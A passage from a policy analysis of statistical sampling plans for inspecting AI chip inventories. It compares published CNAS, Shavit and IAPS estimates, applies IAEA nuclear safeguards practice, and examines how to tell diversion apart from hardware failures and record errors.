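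The same problem arises inside a building, where an inspector can avoid much walking by picking servers and checking all eight modules in each. The stock in the worked example fills 12,500 servers. If the owner removed one module from each of 1,000 servers, opening 29 servers, which means checking 232 modules, gives a 90 percent chance of finding a gap. If the owner instead took 125 whole servers, or replaced them with replicas, opening 29 servers gives only a 25 percent chance of finding one of them. Under the formula, a 90 percent chance then requires opening 229 servers.

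An inspector who checks one randomly chosen module in each of about 230 different servers has about a 90 percent chance of detecting either kind of removal. Once a server is open, checking its other seven modules adds little work and makes detecting scattered removals almost certain.

The IAEA's two-stage plans for baskets of fuel assemblies specify how many baskets to open and how many assemblies to check in each. The same arithmetic applies to servers, but a server is easier to check because all its modules can answer an attestation request at once.

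Sites also differ in size. If one site has 50,000 chips and 50 others have 1,000 each, an inspector who picks sites with equal probability will pick the large one less than 2 percent of the time, although it holds half the chips. Picking sites with probability proportional to the number of chips they hold, and then checking the same number at each, gives every chip an equal chance of being checked.

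Inspectors may have good reasons to sample some chips more often than others. CNAS suggests checking risky buyers more often than trusted cloud companies, and exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer as long as they remain a small part of the market. Lower rates for trusted owners are reasonable, but a complete exemption would let smugglers collect 1,000 chips through 125 orders of eight, and inspectors would never sample any of them. Sampling small orders at a low rate would add few inspections, and smugglers could no longer be sure of avoiding them.

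### Three published estimates

Published figures for AI chip inspections range from a few hundred checks a year to 232,000. Most of the difference comes from what each plan is meant to detect.

CNAS starts with a million exported chips and asks how many checks would reveal that at least 10,000 are missing. Its formula is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − D/N)

Here p is the desired probability, and the other symbols have the same meanings as above. The formula assumes drawing with replacement, so the same chip could come up twice, but this makes a negligible difference for a large stock. CNAS gets 229 checks where the IAEA formula gives 231, and doubles that to about 460 a year so that it can make the statement for any six-month period. The figure of 229 is close to the worked example's 230 because both cases use the same proportion, 1 percent (10,000 of a million for CNAS and 1,000 of 100,000 in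 the example).

CNAS rounds this to a rule that inspectors should check 1 chip in 2,000 each year. The rule still holds as the stock grows, as long as the target stays at 10,000, because the share to check depends only on D. For 10 million chips, it means 5,000 checks a year. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023), which contains an earlier version of the proposal, estimated that 5,000 checks a year would give more than 90 percent confidence against smuggling on the scale of thousands of chips.

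If 10,000 chips were missing, the sample CNAS proposes would reveal it 90 percent of the time. CNAS describes this as 90 percent confidence that large-scale smuggling has not occurred, which is easy to misread because how confident an official should be after a clean sample also depends on what the official believed before. An official who thought smuggling on that scale was 50 percent likely should lower that to about 9 percent, while one who started at 90 percent should still think it about as likely as not.

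Repeating the sample every six months makes the plan stronger, because a stolen chip stays missing. One sample has only a 21 percent chance of revealing that 1,000 chips are gone, but ten samples over five years have a 90 percent chance. Five years is too slow to prevent a training run, though it might deter a company that expects to be in business that long.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, instead proposes a way to detect whether an owner has used chips for a forbidden training run. In this scheme, software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering, and check the fingerprints against training records that the owner must supply. A single fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to prove a violation.

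The number of chips to check in each monitoring period is:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − F)] × (Tm / T)

F = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

A run of H operations lasting T days needs at least H / (a × T) chips, where a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day. Dividing this minimum by C, the number of chips the owner has, gives it as a share of the stock. The second part of F is the chance that a chip has recorded at least one fingerprint during a monitoring period of Tm days. This chance is 95 percent if a chip records one fingerprint every ten days on average and the period is 30 days. The factor Tm / T spreads the checks over the length of the run, since inspectors get several chances.

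Apart from these additions, this is CNAS's formula with F in place of D/N. If a run occupied 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s for a year, detecting it would take 242 checks, or about 20 a month. The figure is a little higher than 230 mainly because 5 percent of the chips would have no fingerprint to find.

Shavit gives results for a stock of 100,000 H100s. They match the formula if a run lasts a year and inspectors draw a sample every 30 days:

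| Operations in the run | H100s needed for a year | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3, a 2020 model) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

Using fewer chips for longer does little to help an owner avoid detection. Each sample is less likely to include one of those chips, but the run spans more samples, and the two effects nearly cancel. Shavit finds that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time raises that chance.

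Shavit assumes a worldwide total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 operations. Such a run needs about 105 of those chips for a year, and finding one of the 105 among 10 million takes about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector makes 1,000 checks a year, the whole world needs 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI now counts 20.2 million frontier chips, which would raise the number to about 470 inspectors with the assumptions otherwise unchanged.

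Shavit's plan checks 2.3 percent of the stock each year, 46 times the share that CNAS proposes. The main reason is that Shavit's plan must be able to find 105 chips, while the CNAS plan must be able to find 10,000. With a target of 105 chips, the CNAS formula would call for about 22,000 checks per million chips every six months.

Shavit's calculation assumes that every chip runs at its full rated speed, so it understates how many chips a real run would use. At 40 percent utilization, a run needs 2.5 times as many chips, and the number of checks falls to about 93,000. But fingerprints from the part of a run that stays within the legal limit do not prove a violation, so Shavit promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. The scheme also depends on recording software that chips do not yet have, and Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold may be impossible to upgrade.

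The third estimate is the hardest to compare with the others because it counts site visits. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald's proposal from IAPS, would require buyers of exported chips to hire private auditors accredited by BIS. About 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 per visit.

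Detecting the loss of one particular chip is much harder than detecting the loss of 10,000. Under CNAS's plan, a given chip has about a 0.02 percent chance of being checked in six months. IAPS can aim for 95 percent because an auditor at a site counts all the servers and then examines a few closely, so one visit may cover thousands of chips. For example, if a million chips were split equally among 140 sites, with about 7,100 at each, then 420 random visits over six months would give each site a 95 percent chance of at least one visit.

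| Estimate | Stock | What inspectors would detect | Chance | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 1 million exported chips | At least 10,000 chips missing | 90% in any six months | About 460 chip checks a year |
| Shavit | 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 | A chip with a fingerprint from a run of about 10^25 operations | 90% within 30 days of the run's end | 232,000 chip checks a year |
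| IAPS | 1 million exported chips | The diversion of one randomly chosen chip | 95% within six months | 840 site visits a year |

The IAPS figure depends heavily on what the count can detect. Counting servers can show that a server is missing, but to find a missing module or a replica, the auditor has to rely on the few servers chosen for closer inspection. If the owner of a site with 890 servers had replaced 125 of them with replicas, opening 17 would give a 90 percent chance of finding one. If the owner had replaced only 10, the auditor would have to open 184, which would probably cost more than $3,000.

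Even so, IAPS's plan would need more visits than the government can make. Five million exported chips would need 4,200 site visits a year, and Grunewald reports that BIS carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls. The proposal therefore relies on private auditors.

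## Telling diversion from breakdowns, repairs and record errors

The sample sizes so far are based on counting every missing chip as a falsified one. In a working data center, chips also break, go back to the maker, move to other sites, or appear on the list under a mistyped serial number. Suppose 1 percent of the 100,000 listed H100s are absent for these reasons and none have been diverted. A random sample of 230 will contain about two of the absent chips on average, the same as if the owner had sold 1,000 chips. An inspector who treated any missing chip as proof of diversion would wrongly accuse this owner nine times out of ten.

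The inspector could instead expect 1 percent of the chips to be missing for innocent reasons and raise the alarm only if the sample contained clearly more. But if 1,000 diverted chips raise the missing share from 1 to 2 percent, the inspector needs a sample of about 1,900 to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The inspector would also have to know the rate of innocent losses accurately, and published failure rates differ greatly, partly because they measure different things.

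### Failures that stop a job and failures that remove a chip

Most published failure figures are counts of interrupted training jobs, because one faulty chip can halt a job that uses thousands. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators at Meta that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Of 678 interruptions, at least 214 came from the accelerators, mostly from their memory. Other causes included software bugs, network cables and storage drives.

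At that rate, a stock of 100,000 chips, with eight to a server, would have about 29 interruptions a day. Salpekar and colleagues estimate 80 a day at that scale, or one every 18 minutes. Neither figure measures how many chips left the building. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. The Meta engineers traced 37 interruptions, all involving wrong numerical results, to seven servers.

Operators can often fix a failure without touching the hardware. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting the job on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a separate study of 256 accelerators.

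A chip can also disappear from its server's software while still in its slot, often because of a loose connection. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces a list of ByteDance's faults in which this accounts for 2.0 percent. An inspector who counted chips using software would record such a chip as missing, but would find it by opening the server.

The most useful figures on physical replacement come from *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), which followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The logs recorded 16,642 critical errors, but staff replaced only six chips: four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults. That is about 0.45 percent of the chips a year overall, with 0.36 percent for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s.

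Six replacements are too few to estimate the replacement rate precisely. Two replaced H100s are consistent with a true rate from about 0.1 to 3 percent a year. The NCSA chips were also busy only about half the time or less, so chips in constant use may wear out faster.

Other figures are much higher. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose engineers cut the daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, which is still about 3 percent a month. These rates cover hardware failures in general, so they put only a loose upper limit on how many accelerators leave.

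CNAS guessed in 2023 that about 5 percent of A100s fail each year. It multiplied the 0.92 percent implied by the chip's specification by about five, because chips in an older supercomputer had failed far more often than their specification implied. The NCSA replaces A100s at less than a tenth of the guessed rate, though some failed chips may not have needed replacing.

### How many chips are away at once

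The share of chips absent on a given day depends on how often chips leave and how long they stay away:

share absent = yearly removal rate × days away / 365

The table applies this to 100,000 chips, with results rounded to the nearest ten. The repair times of 30 and 90 days are assumptions. The last two rows treat every failure as a removal, which overstates the number of chips absent.

| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Absent if repair takes 30 days | Absent if repair takes 90 days |
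|---|---|---|---|
| NCSA, all chips replaced | 0.45% | 40 | 110 |
| NCSA, H100s replaced | 0.82% | 70 | 200 |
| CNAS's guess for A100 failures | 5% | 410 | 1,230 |
| IBM's lower figure, 2% a month | 24% | 1,970 | 5,920 |

A sample of 230 chips has about a 9 percent chance of including at least one absent chip if 40 are absent, and a 61 percent chance if 410 are. Breakdowns alone could therefore cause false leads at anywhere from a few inspections to more than half of them.

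The formula assumes that the repaired chip comes back, but the maker may send a different one, which leaves the old entry wrong until someone corrects it. At 0.45 percent a year, a list that nobody updated would contain about 900 such entries after two years, nearly as many as the 1,000 diverted chips the inspector is looking for.

Remote checks can also fail because a chip cannot respond while its server is down. Cui and colleagues found that servers were available 99.3 to 99.4 percent of the time. At that rate, 600 to 700 of the 100,000 H100s would fail to respond at any moment, even if none had been removed. Two of the recoveries at NCSA took 19 and 23 hours, although the staff only had to reset or restart the equipment. A remote inspector should therefore repeat the request over several days before sending anyone to look.

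### Updating the list before the draw

At a nuclear item facility, the expected difference between the book inventory (the amount that should be present) and the physical stock is zero, even though fuel moves. This is because IAEA inspectors update the book inventory from the facility's records and supporting documents before comparing it with the stock. Likewise, if a chip owner reports a removal before the inspector draws the sample, the chip's absence agrees with the list.

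The number of wrong entries in an inventory depends on how quickly owners report chips that leave. States have until 30 days after the end of the month in which their nuclear inventory changes to report the change to the IAEA, so it can go unreported for about two months. If 5 percent of 100,000 chips left each year and owners took 60 days to report each one, about 820 entries would be wrong at any time. Reporting within a week would reduce that to about 96, and within a day to about 14. A sample of 230 would have about a 3 percent chance of including any of those 14.

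The unalterable daily list proposed earlier would serve this purpose, but owners would still need a way to correct honest mistakes. The IAEA requires every correction to identify the earlier entry it changes, so inspectors have a record of both versions.

Spare chips belong on the list too. Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job would need 5 percent extra capacity to stay available 99.9 percent of the time. For 100,000 chips, that is 5,000 spares. When a technician replaces a failed chip with a spare, the slot holds an unexpected chip and the storeroom is one short. If the list covers both the slots and the storeroom, the inspector can see that the two differences have the same cause.

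### Accounting for a missing chip

When a sampled chip is not in its listed slot, the contents of the slot are the best clue to why. If the slot holds a working H100 whose serial number differs from the listed one by a single character, someone probably mistyped the number, and attestation can confirm which chip it is. A listed spare in the slot suggests a repair. An empty slot could have many explanations, but a non-working replica with a copied label is hard to explain innocently.

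If a failed chip is still on site, the owner can show it to the inspector. Attestation cannot identify a chip that will not start, so the inspector may need the maker to examine it. If the owner has already sent the chip away, the maker can confirm that it received that serial number. Inspectors should get this confirmation directly from the maker, since an owner could forge a receipt. The IAEA similarly matches reported shipments of nuclear material with reported receipts, and it sends states the results twice a year.

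Some chips leave an inventory permanently. The registry that CNAS proposes would require owners to report any chip that is resold, destroyed or lost. A resale is easy to check if the buyer also has to report it, but a report of destruction is weak evidence without the remains.

All of this needs a deadline, or an owner could claim indefinitely that a chip was in transit. The short deadline proposed for mailing in chips would be reasonable for a working chip that is nearby. If a chip is under repair, the maker could confirm by the same deadline that it has received the chip. If an owner fails to send a chip in time, CNAS suggests that BIS could investigate the chip's current and previous owners, check the owner's premises, or temporarily bar the owner from buying more chips.

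### Drawing a follow-up sample

Suppose the owner can explain only one of two missing chips. The unexplained one could be an isolated loss or one of 1,000 that the owner has diverted. A new random sample of 230 distinguishes these possibilities well. The sample has about a 2 percent chance of including another missing chip if the stock has lost only ten, and a 90 percent chance if it has lost 1,000.

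Requiring an unexplained absence in each of two samples before raising the alarm makes a diversion easier to miss. If each sample has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the 1,000 diverted chips, the chance that both do is only 81 percent. To bring that back to 90 percent, the inspector would need about 297 chips in each sample. An honest owner with 40 unexplained absences would then fail both samples about 1 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a single sample of 230.

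If the second sample also contains an unexplained gap, the inspector will want to know how many chips are missing in total. If 20 chips in a further sample of 2,000 were missing without explanation, the total would be between roughly 600 and 1,500, with 95 percent confidence.

The inspector should also check chips from the same server, shipment and storeroom as the missing one, because a thief may have taken several together. These targeted checks cannot replace the random sample, since they reveal little about the rest of the stock. A cluster of missing chips does not prove theft, because faults also cluster, as they did in the seven servers at Meta, and a technician might remove all the chips from a bad server at once.

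### Diversion disguised as failure

An owner who knows that inspectors accept breakdowns could sell working chips and report them as broken, the chip equivalent of overstated nuclear discards.

Comparing failure rates is a weak defense against diversion. At the NCSA's overall rate, 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year. If the owner reported 1,000 false replacements as well, the rate would rise to 1.45 percent, more than three times what was expected. But that is still within the range of 0.1 to 3 percent that is consistent with the NCSA's two H100 replacements, and the owner could plausibly blame heavy use or a bad batch.

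Checking the claims themselves works much better, because by reporting the diverted chips as failures, the owner has moved them from a stratum of 100,000 into a far smaller one. More than two-thirds of the 1,450 claims are false, so choosing two at random and demanding the failed chip or the maker's confirmation for each gives a 90 percent chance of picking at least one false claim. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, there would be 6,000 claims, and 13 checks would give the same chance.

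Spreading the diversion over several years would not help the owner much. If the owner added 200 false failure claims to 450 real ones each year, checking seven claims a year would still give inspectors a 90 percent chance of picking a false one. Inspectors should therefore sample reported failures separately, and owners should keep failed chips until inspectors have had a chance to select some.

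The remaining risk is that the owner presents someone else's broken chip as its own. Dead H100s may be cheap, and a relabeled one could fool an inspector who only reads the label. The maker may be able to identify the real chip from markings inside the package, and its records might show that another customer already returned it. But a maker could help a favored customer by confirming returns that never happened.

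### Who has to explain a missing chip

An inspector can show that a listed chip is absent but usually cannot show where it went. The owner controls the repair logs and shipping papers, so it is reasonable to make the owner explain the absence. Under the IAEA's rules, a discrepancy that nobody can resolve may lead to a finding that declared material is "unaccountably missing", which is weaker than a finding that the state diverted it.

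US export law similarly distinguishes warning signs from knowledge of diversion. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a chip company is not liable for what a reseller does with its products unless the company has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. But warning signs create a duty to inquire, and the company cannot protect itself by avoiding the answers. An unexplained gap in an inventory could likewise oblige the owner to investigate and accept more inspections, even though it would not be enough to convict anyone of smuggling.

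The IAEA lists denial of access as an example of a possible anomaly, its term for an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion. If chip inspectors did not also treat denial of access as a possible anomaly, an owner hiding a diversion would be better off refusing them access than letting them find an empty slot.

An honest owner may also be the victim of theft. States must file a special report with the IAEA when losses of nuclear material exceed specified limits. Unlike nuclear accounting, chip accounting needs separate entries for theft and accidental loss, because a stolen chip could be running in a secret cluster, while one that burned in a fire is no longer a concern. Inspectors should keep looking for a stolen chip even after they have cleared the owner.

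Making owners explain every gap would be hardest on those that kept poor records before any agreement existed, such as a company that scrapped chips years ago and has no receipts. Nuclear agreements begin with an initial report of all the material a state holds, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Chip owners could likewise start with a full count of their current chips and account only for those that disappear afterward. Because this would let owners leave out chips they had already diverted, inspectors should compare the first count with the makers' sales records and ask about large differences.
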